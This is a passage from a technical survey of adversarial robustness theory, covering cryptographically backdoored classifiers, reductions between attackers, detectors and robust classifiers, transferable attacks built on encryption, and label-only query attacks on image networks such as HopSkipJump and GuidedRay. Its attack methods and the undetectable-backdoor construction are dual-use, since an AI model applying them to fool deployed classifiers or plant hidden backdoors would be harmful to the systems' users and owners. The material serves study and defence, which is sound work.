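The reply justifies looking for such gaps, but an exponentially large search space doesn't make a search hard. The space of possible changes is just as large for independent coordinates, where a polynomial-time attack always works. The signature construction also avoids having to make h robust, since it prevents h from labeling an altered x. If a camera signed its pictures in the same way, this would protect against later changes to the files, but not against stickers on a stop sign, because the camera would sign the picture of the altered sign.

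Later work used the same tools for other purposes. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows how a dishonest trainer can use signatures to build a classifier where every input has a nearby adversarial example, but only the holder of a secret key can find these examples efficiently. Cryptography can also help an attacker who has no such key, as in transferable attacks built on encryption. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) studies when a single attack works against a whole class of defenders with limited computing power.

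## Turning an attacker or a detector into a robust classifier

Reductions can also turn an attacker into a defence. If an attacker reliably finds a classifier's errors with few queries, a defender can run the same attack during training and correct the errors it finds. Ashtiani and colleagues used this idea to prove that a good enough attacker lets a learner find a robust classifier from few examples. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, started from a detector, which is a classifier that may reject an input instead of labelling it.

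### Perfect adversaries and witness sets

Ashtiani and colleagues define an adversary that receives n points and can query a classifier from a known class, such as all half-planes. They call an allowed alteration of a point an adversarial example if it changes the classifier's label. A *perfect* adversary returns an adversarial example for every point that has one, and its query complexity depends on n. An adversary is *proper* if it queries only allowed alterations of the given points, and *non-adaptive* if it fixes all its queries in advance.

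Suppose the classifiers are half-planes and the attacker may change each point's two coordinates by a total of at most 1 unit. The reachable points form a diamond. As in multi-line search, checking the corners is enough. If all four get the same label as the centre, so does the whole diamond. Otherwise, a corner with a different label is an adversarial example. A perfect, proper, non-adaptive adversary therefore needs only 5n queries for n points.

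The centre and the four corners form a *witness set*, meaning that for every classifier in the class, their labels determine whether the centre has an adversarial example. Every perfect non-adaptive adversary provides such sets, because its queries for a given point are fixed in advance and the answers determine whether it returns anything.

If the attacker may instead move each point by a straight-line distance of up to 1, the reachable points form a disc, and no finite witness set exists because some line always cuts off a sliver of the disc that contains none of the queried points. Ashtiani and colleagues therefore consider a tolerant version, in which either answer is acceptable if the nearest change of label lies between distance 1 and 1 + γ. The corners of a regular polygon around the disc then suffice. Their number grows like 1/√γ and is 23 for γ = 0.01.

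This doesn't help much in high dimensions, because for a fixed γ the number of queries a proper adversary needs per point still grows exponentially with the dimension, as it does for near-optimal evasion with straight-line distance.

### From an attacker to a learner

Suppose some classifier h* in the class correctly labels all inputs and all their allowed alterations. The learner doesn't know h*, but it can still simulate a proper adversary's attack on h*, because every query is an allowed alteration of some training input and h* must give it that input's label. In the half-plane example, the learner adds the four corners of each diamond to the training set with the label of the centre. A thousand examples become 5,000, and any line that classifies all 5,000 correctly is robust on the original thousand.

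The same approach works for any perfect proper adversary. If a classifier h answers the adversary's queries the same way as h*, the adversary produces the same output for both. It finds no adversarial examples for h*, so it finds none for h. Because the adversary is perfect, this means h has none on the training inputs.

Ashtiani and colleagues prove that the classifier is also robust on new inputs. They use a compression scheme, which picks a few labelled points that are enough to reconstruct the whole classifier. If a classifier that depends on so few points is robust on all the training examples, it is probably robust on new inputs too. The scheme may pick some of the added points, so the proof replaces each of these with the training example it came from and a few bits that record which query it was.

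The learner needs on the order of t·log²t examples to get the adversarial risk below r. Here t = V/r², and V is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. The theorem assumes that the number of queries grows linearly with n and that the class has a compression scheme that always returns one of its own classifiers.

A more direct argument, which is not in their paper, avoids the second assumption. If the adversary makes C queries per point, h is robust on an example exactly when it gives the right label to C + 1 known points. A sample of m examples then counts as (C + 1)m points, and the standard bounds on sample size depend only logarithmically on this number. For half-planes, where V is 3, a standard bound requires about 1,700 examples to get ordinary risk below 5% with 99% confidence, and about 2,010 to do the same for adversarial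 risk with the diamonds. The sample size also grows like 1/r instead of 1/r², apart from logarithmic factors.

When Ashtiani and colleagues published their result, the best general bound for robust learning could be exponential in V. The 2026 theorem on optimal VC rates, mentioned in the previous section, removed this gap without using an attacker. But the learner with an attacker has the advantage of returning a classifier from the class itself. For some classes with V = 1, no learner that must do this can guarantee robustness from any finite number of examples. The direct argument therefore shows that no perfect proper adversary can attack those classes with a constant number of queries per point.

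### Attackers that adapt or miss

The theorem holds for adaptive adversaries. Their queries can depend on earlier answers, so q queries can involve up to 2^q − 1 different points, but the learner doesn't have to include all of these in the witness set. On h*, every answer is the label of the original input, so the adversary always follows the same path and makes the same q queries.

Proper queries are more important. An attacker that may query distant points can find the boundary of a half-plane by binary search, but a learner can't simulate this attack because it doesn't have h*'s labels for those points.

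The guarantee can fail if the attacker misses even a few adversarial examples. Suppose the attacker on half-planes never checks the right-hand corner. If one class lies on the vertical line x = 0 and the other on x = 3, the learner may choose the boundary x = 0.9. The attack then finds no adversarial examples, although every input in the first class is vulnerable to a move to the right.

The loss is smaller if the attacker's success rate on every classifier is at least α times the adversarial risk. If the attack succeeds on at most 5% of inputs and α = 1/2, the adversarial risk is at most 10%. Głuch and Urbanke's attackers don't guarantee this, because they may fail on a fraction κ of the classifiers that a particular learning algorithm produces. Training against such an attacker changes the learning algorithm and may favour the classifiers on which the attacker fails.

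In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) study learners that don't know which alterations are allowed. Their learner gives its current classifier and a labelled example to an attacker, which returns a misclassified alteration if it finds one. The learner then updates the classifier and repeats this until no attack on the training set succeeds. With a perfect attacker, this works if and only if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes that even the best learner may make when examples arrive one at a time. This dimension is about 10 for 1,024 thresholds on a line and infinite for all thresholds on a line, although V = 1.

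With an imperfect attacker, the learner of Montasser and colleagues returns the first classifier that survives enough attacks in a row. If the Littlestone dimension is 10 and some classifier in the class always withstands the attacker, surviving 137 attacks in a row is enough to bring the attacker's success rate below 5% with 99% confidence. The learner needs at most 1,507 examples. But the guarantee covers only the attacker used in training, and a stronger one may succeed far more often. Montasser and colleagues leave open what happens if the attacker changes over time.

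### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr calls a detector robust on an input x up to distance ε if it labels x correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every point within ε of x. Rejecting x itself counts as an error, since otherwise a detector could simply reject everything. Any detector that is robust up to distance ε yields a classifier that is robust up to ε/2. To label a possibly altered input x̂, the classifier does the following:

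1. Run the detector on x̂. If it returns a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all points within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and return the label of that point.
3. If there is no such point, guess.

The attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to get x̂, and the search covers only points within ε/2 of x̂. By the triangle inequality, every point in the search is within ε of x, so a detector that is robust on x gives none of them a wrong label. The search always finds a point that the detector accepts, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it.

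The conversion does not increase the error rates. If the detector is robust on 75% of inputs at distance ε, the classifier is robust on at least 75% at distance ε/2. The classifier is also at least as accurate as the detector on unaltered inputs, since it changes the detector's output only where the detector rejected.

An example shows why the distance has to be halved. Suppose the inputs of two classes sit at 0 and 1.2 on a line, and the detector accepts only points within 0.15 of either. The detector is robust up to distance 1. If an attacker moves an input from 0 to 0.5, a search of radius 0.5 covers the points from 0 to 1 and finds only the right label. If the attacker moves it to 0.7, a search of radius 0.7 reaches 1.4 and may return the wrong label. Error-correcting codes have the same limit. If each bit is sent three times, the receiver can detect two errors but correct only one.

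### How much rejection helps

Conversely, a classifier that is robust up to ε/2 yields a detector that is robust up to ε. The detector rejects an input if the classifier gives a different label to any point within ε/2 of it. Suppose the detector accepted a wrong label for an input x̂ at distance ε from x. The classifier would then give that wrong label to the midpoint between x and x̂, which is ε/2 from x, so the classifier wouldn't be robust on x. The detector can be less accurate than the classifier on unaltered inputs, because it rejects any input within ε/2 of the classifier's boundary.

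Tramèr states the converse for any measure of distance, but the proof needs a midpoint between inputs. If inputs are bit strings and the attacker may flip one bit, no string is half a flip away, so the construction never rejects. Midpoints do exist for the usual distances between vectors of real numbers. In that case, allowing a classifier to reject inputs exactly doubles the distance at which it can be robust, if running time doesn't matter.

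This factor applies when rejecting an altered input is not counted as an error. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) counts it as an error to reject an input that has moved by less than aε, where a is between 0 and 1. For two classes, with the best choice of rejection zone, the paper's construction needs a classifier that is robust up to (1 + a)ε/2. This radius is ε/2 for a = 0 and 0.75ε for a = 1/2. At a = 1 it reaches ε, and rejecting no longer gives an advantage. The paper proves that its bound can't be improved in general.

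This drawback can be substantial in practice. Chen and colleagues tested a detector for handwritten digits that had a robust accuracy of 75.5% when attackers could change each pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. But for 99.3% of the test images, it rejected at least one version in which no pixel had changed by more than 0.02.

The factor also depends on the point around which the classifier is robust. *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) applies Tramèr's construction to a learner that sees the altered test inputs before labeling them. The resulting classifier is only guaranteed to be robust around a point partway between the original and the altered input, so the proof divides the path into three steps of ε/3 instead of two steps of ε/2.

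### Which resources a reduction preserves

Tramèr's classifier needs no additional training data because it uses the trained detector as it is. But its search can take impossibly long. For a 32 × 32 colour image, changing each of the 3,072 values by up to four steps out of 255 gives about 10²⁹³¹ possible images, and checking them all would take one detector query per image.

A reduction may preserve samples, queries or running time, but rarely all three, and it carries over a lower bound only for a resource that it preserves. Planting fake caps on the sphere preserves the number of queries but weakens α and κ. The reduction of Ashtiani and colleagues keeps the number of examples small but doesn't bound the time needed to find a classifier that fits all the added points.

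Lower bounds on the training data that robust classifiers need therefore also apply to detectors, at twice the distance. (For a similar limit, on the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, Tramèr's paper gives half the distance, which must be a slip.) Computational hardness results don't apply to detectors in the same way, because an efficient detector would yield only an inefficient classifier.

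The detector must also be robust against attackers with unlimited computing power. The signature classifier from the previous section is an efficient detector that polynomial-time attackers can't defeat. But nearby inputs with forged signatures exist, and the search in step 2 could find one and return its wrong label.

### An audit of 14 detectors

Tramèr used the reduction to check published claims about detectors. If a detector's reported accuracy implies a classifier far more robust than any known, either the detector is an unrecognised breakthrough or the claim is probably wrong. This inference assumes that unlimited computing time would not make robust classifiers much easier to build. Tramèr supports this assumption with evidence that the bottleneck is data. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, classifiers can already reach 100% robust accuracy on their training images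 but not on new ones.

The audit covered 14 detectors. Where a paper gave no robust accuracy, Tramèr estimated it by subtracting from 100% the rates of rejected unaltered inputs, missed attacks and ordinary misclassifications. This tends to understate the claimed robustness because the errors can overlap. Twelve of the 14 detectors still implied classifiers more robust than the best then known, though two of them by only 2 and 7 percentage points.

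For example, Miller and colleagues' 2019 results amount to at least 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of Euclidean length 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at length 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Most of the detector papers had tested only fixed attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector, and later attacks broke many of the detectors.

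Classifiers have improved since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the results from RobustBench, the standard leaderboard, whose newest entry dates from 2024. The table compares these results with five of the claims. Distances are either the largest change to any pixel value (ℓ∞) or straight-line distance (ℓ2).

| Detector's claim | Best classifier at half the distance, in the audit | Best classifier on RobustBench |
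|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: 96% at ℓ∞ 4/255 | 85% | at most 95.2%, even without an attack |
| CIFAR-10: 81% at ℓ∞ 20/255 | 59% | 75.3% at 8/255 |
| CIFAR-10: 80% at ℓ∞ 26/255 | 44% | 75.3% at 8/255 |
| CIFAR-10: 90% at ℓ2 1.7 | 66% | 87.3% at 0.5 |
| ImageNet: 76% at ℓ∞ 10/255 | 30% | 62.1% at 4/255 |

In every row, the leaderboard tests a distance shorter than half the detector's. This makes the task easier, but the best classifier still falls short of the claim. The audit's conclusion therefore stands for at least these five detectors. The leaderboard has no entry near 1.45 to compare with the claim of Miller and colleagues. Existing classifiers may already match some milder claims. One detector's 68% on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, implies a classifier with that accuracy at 1/255. The best listed classifier gets 78.8% right without an attack and 62.1% at 4/255, so it may already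 reach 68% at 1/255.

Tramèr also compared certified defences, whose robust accuracy is mathematically proved. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and an efficient certified detector had 37% at 8/255. At twice these distances, the classifier had 33% and the detector 32%. In both comparisons, the detector's accuracy was close to the classifier's at half the distance, which is roughly consistent with the factor of 2 in the reductions.

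## Whether one attack can fool every defender

Papernot and colleagues altered digits to fool their own substitute network, and most of these digits also fooled MetaMind's network. Attacks often transfer between models in this way. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, first posted in 2025 and revised in 2026, Głuch, Goldwasser and Struss ask whether a single attack fools every model for a task if each model has some attack that fools it.

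In classification, a single attack can fool every defender if it may use roughly the square of the defenders' computing power. For tasks where a question can have many valid answers, there is a counterexample in which the attacker's computational advantage is slightly smaller than that.

### What counts as an attack or a defence

Every party in this model has a computing budget, measured in circuit gates, which roughly corresponds to running time. A *learning task* is a probability distribution over pairs (D, h), where D is an input distribution and h is the true labelling. A random draw picks one pair before anyone moves. All parties know the task, but they learn about the chosen pair only from labelled examples. Without this draw, a circuit could have the right answers built in.

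A *transferable attack* is a circuit that produces inputs without seeing any model. Defenders label each input and may also flag it as suspicious. The attack has to meet two conditions against every defender within a given budget:

- **Transferability:** the defender mislabels at least a share c of the attack's inputs.
- **Indistinguishability:** the defender's flag rates on attack inputs and on natural inputs differ by less than s.

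An attacker can easily meet either condition alone, by sending strange inputs whose labels nobody can guess or natural inputs that nobody has reason to flag.

In an *adversarial defence*, the defender publishes an accurate model f and a rule for flagging inputs, but keeps the rule's random bits secret. The attacker studies f and the rule before sending its inputs. The defence succeeds if, for every attacker within a given budget, either f labels most of the attacker's inputs correctly or the rule flags them at a noticeably different rate than it flags natural inputs.

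A transferable attack works against a whole class of defenders at once without querying any of them. However, there is no limit ε on how far it may move an input, and the attacker can send anything that defenders can't tell from natural data. The flagging rule also has to meet a weaker requirement than Tramèr's detectors, since only its overall flag rate has to change.

### "For every" and "there exists"

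A task without a transferable attack may still have no defence. Each attack on such a task has a defender that withstands it, but the defender may differ from attack to attack. A defence requires a single defender that withstands every attack.

The four-pocket example, where the cluster holds 30% of all inputs, shows the difference. Suppose an attack succeeds if it pushes at least 10% of all inputs into the error set. An attack can succeed against any one of the four classifiers by sending the whole cluster to that classifier's bad pocket. But no single attack succeeds against all four, because at least one pocket receives 7.5% of all inputs or less, and the attack fails against the classifier whose bad pocket that is.

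Random choices remove this deadlock. If the defender picks one of the four classifiers at random and keeps the choice secret, no map pushes more than 7.5% of inputs into the error set on average, so the defender wins. If the attacker needed only 7.5%, it would win by splitting the cluster evenly. By von Neumann's min-max theorem, every finite game in which one side's gain is the other's loss has a value that both sides can guarantee by choosing their moves at random. So for any success threshold, either the attacker can reach it on average or the defender can keep the attacker below it.

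### Watermarks as a third possibility

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) uses a game of this kind to prove that every learnable classification task has at least one of three things: a defence, a transferable attack or a watermark. The watermark lets the owner of a model f prove that somebody has copied it. The owner prepares secret questions that look like natural inputs. Anyone who has f but a much smaller budget than the owner gets too many of them wrong, even after trying to repair the model. Someone with the owner's budget can train a model from scratch that answers them correctly, so the test doesn't identify independent developers as copiers.

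In the game, some parties plant watermarks and others try to remove them. A remover has to recognize the secret questions or answer them correctly. A defender needs the same skills, so if the removers win, their strategy yields a defence. If the planters win, their questions are a watermark when someone with the owner's budget can answer them, and a transferable attack when nobody with that budget can.

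Głuch, Goldwasser and Struss point out that a watermark is also a transferable attack against the parties with the smaller budget. These parties fail on the secret questions even when they have f, so they would also fail without it. This reduces the three possibilities to two, attack or defence, although the earlier proof gives poor constants.

### Attack or defence

To get better constants, they set up a game directly between attackers and defenders of the same small size. The attacker chooses a circuit that outputs an input, and the defender chooses a circuit that returns a label and a flag. Leaving out a small correction, the defender's score is

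Pr[correct label]/(1 − c) + (difference in flag rates)/s.

If the value of the game is below 1, the attacker has a random mix of circuits that keeps every small defender's score below 1. Each of the score's two terms is then also below 1. The mix is therefore a transferable attack, because every small defender labels less than a fraction 1 − c of the inputs correctly and its flag rates differ by less than s.

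If the value is at least 1, the defender has a random mix B that scores about 1 or more against every small attacker. B may mislabel too many natural inputs to serve as the published model, so the defender publishes an ordinary trained classifier f and uses B only inside the flagging rule. A secret coin toss selects one of two checks:

- Flag x if B flags it.
- Flag x if B's label for it differs from f(x).

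If B's flags distinguish an attacker's inputs from natural ones, the first check detects the attack. If they don't, B's score must come from correct labels, so B labels most of the attacker's inputs correctly. When f mislabels one of these inputs, it therefore usually disagrees with B. Disagreement is less common on natural inputs, so the second check flags the attacker's inputs at a higher rate unless f labels most of them correctly.

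Unlike the attackers that a defence faces, the attackers in the game never see f. This makes little difference, because an attacker in the game can train its own model with the same learning algorithm. B's random choices have to stay secret, like the choice of pocket in the earlier example.

Let S be the larger budget. The result shows that if every defence of size about S loses to some attacker of size well below √S, then a single attack of size about S fools every defender of size well below √S. This attack is larger than the ones it replaces, and the defenders it fools are smaller than the ones they defeated.

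### Why the winner needs a quadratic advantage

The best random mix may involve an astronomical number of circuits. By a theorem of Lipton and Young, a small sample from the mix does nearly as well. Against N possible opponents,

k = ln N/(2γ²)

circuits are enough, where γ is the loss one accepts as a share of the range of possible scores. For circuits with g gates, ln N grows like g·log g. The winner therefore has to combine about g·log g circuits of g gates each, which takes about g² gates apart from logarithms.

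The constants omitted from this estimate are very large. For the first set of constants they report for the new proof, γ is about 0.00007, so 1/(2γ²) is about 90 million. By this calculation, which is not in their paper, an attack that fools every defender with a million gates would need about 10²¹ gates instead of 10¹². That size comes from their proof, and much smaller attacks may exist. It remains open whether less than a quadratic advantage is always enough for classification.

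Głuch and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb for defenders based on their similar theorem. They say that against an adversary with budget T, a budget of T² is enough to construct a defence if one exists, so failing to construct one is evidence of a transferable attack. This seems too optimistic, because the theorem proves that a circuit of that size exists but gives no practical way to find it among exponentially many candidates. A defence may therefore exist even if a team with budget T² fails to build one.

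### When a dichotomy is nearly empty

A theorem that promises an attack or a defence is only as useful as the weaker of the two. Głuch, Goldwasser and Struss compare their constants with the best they could extract from the earlier proof:

| Proof | Attack: error it causes | Attack: flag difference allowed | Defence: error allowed | Defence: flag difference guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.0005 |
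| Later | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.001 |
| Earlier | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.000005 |
| Later | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.00005 |

With the constants in the first row, an attack can count as indistinguishable even if a defender flags 57% of its inputs and no natural ones. Meeting this standard often takes no skill. An attacker who knows of strange inputs whose labels nobody can guess can send them 42% of the time and natural inputs otherwise. Defenders mislabel half of the strange inputs, for an error of 0.21, and the rates at which they flag the attack's inputs and natural inputs differ by at most 0.42. The attack therefore counts as indistinguishable, even though any defender can recognize every strange input.

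The same trick works for every constant the earlier proof can give. That proof yields attacks with transferability c and indistinguishability 1 − 2c, where c is below 1/4. The crude attack has a flag difference of 2c, which is always below 1 − 2c. The earlier dichotomy therefore holds trivially for any task with such strange inputs. In the second row, the attacker could send strange inputs less than 2% of the time, adding at most 0.01 to the error. An attack that causes an error of 0.21 under this limit must be genuinely hard to detect.

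The defence in the first row is also weak. An attacker that avoids detection may make f wrong on up to 92% of its inputs, while tossing a coin for each label would be wrong on only 50%. In the earlier proof, the defence's error bound is slightly more than 4c, so a smaller c improves the defence but allows the attack to be easier to detect. The later proof can make s small independently of c, and its error bound for the defence can approach 2c.

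The small differences in the last column are still a problem in the later result. A difference of 0.001 could mean that the defender flags 50.1% of attack inputs and 50.0% of natural ones. The defender would need about five million inputs to tell these rates apart with 99% confidence, and about two billion for the difference of 0.00005 in the last row. Even then, the defender would know only that an attack was under way, not which inputs were part of it. The theorem also allows the attack to exist for some input lengths and the defence for others.

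### Hiding the label with public-key encryption

Some tasks have a defence. Suppose inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and the label changes from 0 to 1 at an unknown threshold. If the largest training example with label 0 is 412 and the smallest with label 1 is 431, the defender flags everything from 413 to 430. The classifier can be wrong only in this range, so the defender flags every error, however powerful the attacker is. If all numbers are equally likely, only 1.8% of natural inputs are flagged. Głuch and colleagues prove that similar defences exist for all tasks whose VC dimension is not too large.

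A task with a transferable attack has to be harder in some way. Głuch, Goldwasser and Struss construct one from public-key encryption, where anyone can encrypt a message with the public key but only the owner of the secret key can decrypt it. Each natural input consists of a public key, a random bit and an encryption of that bit. The true label is whatever the encrypted part decrypts to. The task is trivial to learn, because on natural inputs the visible bit is always the label. The attack works as follows:

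1. Copy the public key from a natural input.
2. Toss two coins to get the bits y and y′.
3. Send the public key, the visible bit y′ and an encryption of y.

The visible bit is now wrong half the time. A defender that could detect this, or guess the label better than chance, could break the encryption. Every polynomial-size defender therefore mislabels about half of the attacked inputs, and flags them at a rate negligibly different from its rate on natural inputs. The attacker needs only one natural input and one encryption, so it doesn't need more resources than the defenders.

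The earlier construction by Głuch and colleagues needed fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. In their task, a line divides a circle into two classes, and half of the inputs are encrypted. The attacker estimates the line and sends encrypted points close to it, so defenders can't tell that these inputs are unusually hard. If the attacker's classifier has error ε, the defenders' error on the attack is about 5ε, or 5% when ε is 1%. Defenders may be larger than the attacker, but only up to a limit of order 1/ε².

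Public-key encryption can also add a transferable attack to any existing task. The construction attaches a public key and an encryption of 0 to every input. The true label is the original label, flipped if the encrypted bit is 1. Natural inputs therefore keep their original labels, but an attacker can encrypt a random bit instead of 0. As with the signature-based classifiers, the effect comes entirely from material added to the data, so the construction doesn't explain why attacks on image classifiers transfer.

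Transferable attacks still require some computational hardness. Głuch and colleagues prove that a transferable attack on defenders at least as large as the attacker yields two distributions that are easy to sample and statistically far apart, but computationally hard to distinguish. Cryptographers can normally build pseudorandom generators from such a pair, but that construction may fail here because sampling from these distributions requires examples from the task.

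### When a question has many right answers

In a generative task, such as writing a proof, a question can have many valid answers. The argument for classification then fails at the second check, which works only because two different labels can't both be correct. B and f can give different proofs that are both valid, so a disagreement between them no longer shows that f is wrong.

Głuch, Goldwasser and Struss construct a generative task with neither a transferable attack nor a defence. The task uses a long computation whose steps must be done one after another, so extra processors hardly speed it up. Each question is a checkpoint from this computation, with a short proof that it is genuine. The question's *level*, ℓ, is the number of steps completed at that checkpoint. A valid answer is any genuine checkpoint at least √ℓ steps further on. Fewer than one in a billion natural questions have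 a level above 30. Half of all questions are encrypted so that their level is hidden but they can still be computed on.

A model can answer natural questions by storing a few later checkpoints. But every answer is also a valid question, so an attacker can feed the model's answers back to it. Each round raises the question's level ℓ by at least √ℓ, so the level passes one million after about 2,000 rounds. Training with budget S can't reach checkpoints much beyond level S, so the model fails after at most order √S rounds. The attacker then encrypts the question the model failed on and sends it half the time, and sends natural, unencrypted questions the rest of the time. The model gets about a quarter or more of these inputs wrong, and the defender can't distinguish the inputs from natural ones.

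A defender that computes after it receives a question can withstand this attack. Given a question at level ℓ, it continues from the question's checkpoint for √ℓ steps, under encryption if necessary. At level one million, this takes 1,000 steps. An attacker with a budget of order S can't produce genuine checkpoints much beyond level S, so order √S steps are always enough. Głuch, Goldwasser and Struss call this kind of defence an *active adversarial defence*. Since it withstands every attack of size S, there is no transferable attack of that size. The attack in the previous paragraph rules out an ordinary defence.

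The number of valid answers is one reason this doesn't contradict the result for classification. Another is that the construction falls slightly short of a quadratic advantage, because the sequential computation allows some speed-up. If S is 10¹² and the speed-up exponent in the theorem is 0.9, the defender's budget scales as S^0.56, which is about 5 million, compared with one million for √S. It is an open question whether generative tasks always have an attack or a defence at a quadratic or larger polynomial advantage.

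A variant of the task uses data instead of computing time. Each level is the number of digital signatures a party has collected from examples. A defender trained on K examples needs only about √K fresh examples to answer a question.

The paper presents the time-based result as formal evidence that more computation at inference time can make AI systems more robust. It cites experiments in which reasoning models resisted attacks better when they computed for longer, and others in which longer computation could make them less resistant once attackers saw the reasoning. The proof supports a narrower conclusion because it limits the published model to well below √S computation per question, while the active defender may use more than √S. Without that limit, the defender could publish the active procedure as its model. The active defender in the proof also doesn't use its trained model when it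 answers, unlike a language model that reasons for longer.

For classification, an active defence offers no such advantage. The defender can include its later computation in the flagging rule and flag every input where the result differs from the published model's output. This turns an active defence into an ordinary one of about the same total size.

### Assumptions behind the results

| Result | What it assumes |
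|---|---|
| Attack or defence for classification | One correct label per input, and a learner with about √S gates. No cryptography |
| Transferable attack with a hidden bit | Secure public-key encryption |
| Neither attack nor defence for a generative task | Homomorphic encryption in which any string can serve as a public key, proofs of correct computation that can be extended step by step, and computations that can't be sped up much in parallel |
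| Variant with data instead of time | The same kind of encryption, unforgeable signatures, and short proofs that one knows many signatures without revealing them |

Regev's encryption scheme, their example for the hidden-bit attack, relies on unstructured lattices, and homomorphic encryption can too. The quantum attack that Anthropic published in November 2026 concerns structured lattices, so it doesn't affect these constructions when they use unstructured ones. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic's other three papers increased the company's confidence in unstructured lattices.

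## Trained neural networks that reveal only their labels

Most of the evidence about attacking trained image classifiers comes from experiments. Researchers build an attack that uses only the classifier's label for each query, then measure how small a change it finds within a given number of queries. Simple geometry explains much of what they measure, but the published figures do not measure query complexity.

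### A boundary point, a direction and a step

Many label-only attacks build on one from Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*. It starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, such as the original blended with random noise, and then repeats these steps:

1. Search by repeated halving along the line from the wrong image to the original, and stop just before the label changes back. This gives a point next to the decision boundary.
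2. Query many random points very close to it. Average their directions, counting a direction as positive if the label there is wrong and as negative if it is right. The average estimates the direction at right angles to the boundary.
3. Move in that direction, further into the wrong side. If the label there is right, halve the step and try again.
4. Return to step 1 from the new point, which usually leads to a boundary point closer to the original.

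*PopSkipJump* (2021) gives the precision of the halving as d^(−3/2) times the current distance, where d is the number of values in the image. Reaching that precision takes about 18 queries for a 32 × 32 colour image (d = 3,072) and 26 for a 224 × 224 one (d = 150,528). Step 2 uses most of the queries, with 100 random probes in the first round and 100√t in round t.

### Why the direction takes order d queries

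Suppose the boundary is flat near the point. A random direction of length 1 has a component of only about √(2/(πd)) at right angles to the boundary, and the label reveals the sign of that component. Averaging B probes preserves this component, while the rest shrinks to a length of about 1/√B. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true direction is therefore about

1/√(1 + πd/(2B)).

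An estimate within 45° takes πd/2 probes, which is about 4,800 for the small image and 236,000 for the large one. As with the hidden cap, the number of probes is proportional to the dimension. If every direction is equally likely, the counting bound implies that no method can avoid this.

With the first round's 100 probes, the estimate is 82° off for the small image and 89° off for the large one. The attack still makes progress because the steps from successive rounds add up and their random errors partly cancel.

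It also doesn't need an accurate direction if the boundary is close. Let D be the distance from the original image to a flat boundary. Moving in a direction whose cosine with the shortest path is c reaches the boundary after a distance of D/c. An attacker that may move by ε therefore needs only a cosine of D/ε. When ε is much larger than D, this takes about

(πd/2) · (D/ε)²

probes. For the large image, ε = 10D requires about 2,400 probes instead of 236,000. A defence that triples D makes the attack roughly nine times as expensive, as long as ε is still well above D.

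Chen, Jordan and Wainwright's measurements fit the flat-boundary formula only loosely. On ImageNet, the median distance at which their attack fooled a 50-layer network (ResNet-50) was 9.75 after 1,000 queries, 2.30 after 5,000 and 0.84 after 20,000. The distance fell about twelvefold, while the formula predicts about a fourfold reduction. The attack probably starts at a distant part of a curved boundary and moves to nearer parts, which the formula doesn't account for.

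They found that their attack matched a white-box attack, which reached 0.96, after 10,000 to 15,000 queries. But the white-box attack had to produce a particular wrong label, while theirs could produce any wrong label. When theirs also had to produce a particular label, it didn't match the white-box attack within 25,000 queries.

### Searching fewer dimensions

If the attacker draws its probes from an n-dimensional subspace, n replaces d in the formula. *QEBA* (2020) does this by drawing random n-dimensional vectors and mapping them to images. If each colour is constant on blocks of 4 × 4 pixels, a 224 × 224 image has 9,408 free values instead of 150,528, and finding the best direction within the subspace takes a sixteenth as many probes as finding the best direction in the full space.

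However, the true direction may lie mostly outside the subspace. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between the two. With few probes, the restriction multiplies the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true direction by about ρ√(d/n), which is 4ρ in this example. For a random subspace, ρ is typically √(n/d), so there is typically no gain. Reducing the dimension therefore saves queries only if the attacker already knows something about where the classifier is weak. Attackers often know this for image classifiers, which tend to be sensitive to smooth patterns.

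*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026) gets its subspace from an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image into k numbers and reconstruct it. After 1,000 queries against a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the altered images had an average similarity to the originals of 0.977, where 1 means identical. A pixel-based attack with a similar search rule reached 0.682. The method adds the difference between two reconstructions to the original image. One of the reconstructions is fixed for any given image, so the attack on that image searches at most k dimensions, although the paper argues that using the difference lets it search up to 2k.

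### Two attacks from 2026

Other attacks limit the largest change to any single pixel value and move every value up or down by the same amount, so they only have to choose a sign for each value. DPAttack, introduced in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), computes its starting signs from the image's frequencies, without any queries. It then flips whole runs of equal signs, which leaves between 6,000 and 20,000 units to choose from on ImageNet instead of about 150,000.

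*GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the harder problem of producing one particular wrong label. The attack takes a photograph that already has this label, varies it by rotation, cropping or noise, and records whether each pixel value is higher or lower than in the image under attack. It tests each resulting pattern of signs with a single query. Once a pattern produces the chosen label, the attack shrinks the change by flipping blocks of signs.

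Liu and colleagues tested 200 images, and Yuan and colleagues 1,000 per dataset. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Attack | Network and images | Largest change | Success within 1,000 queries | Success within 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPAttack, any wrong label | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.05 | 97.5% | 100% |
| GuidedRay, chosen label | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 31.3% | 81.0% |
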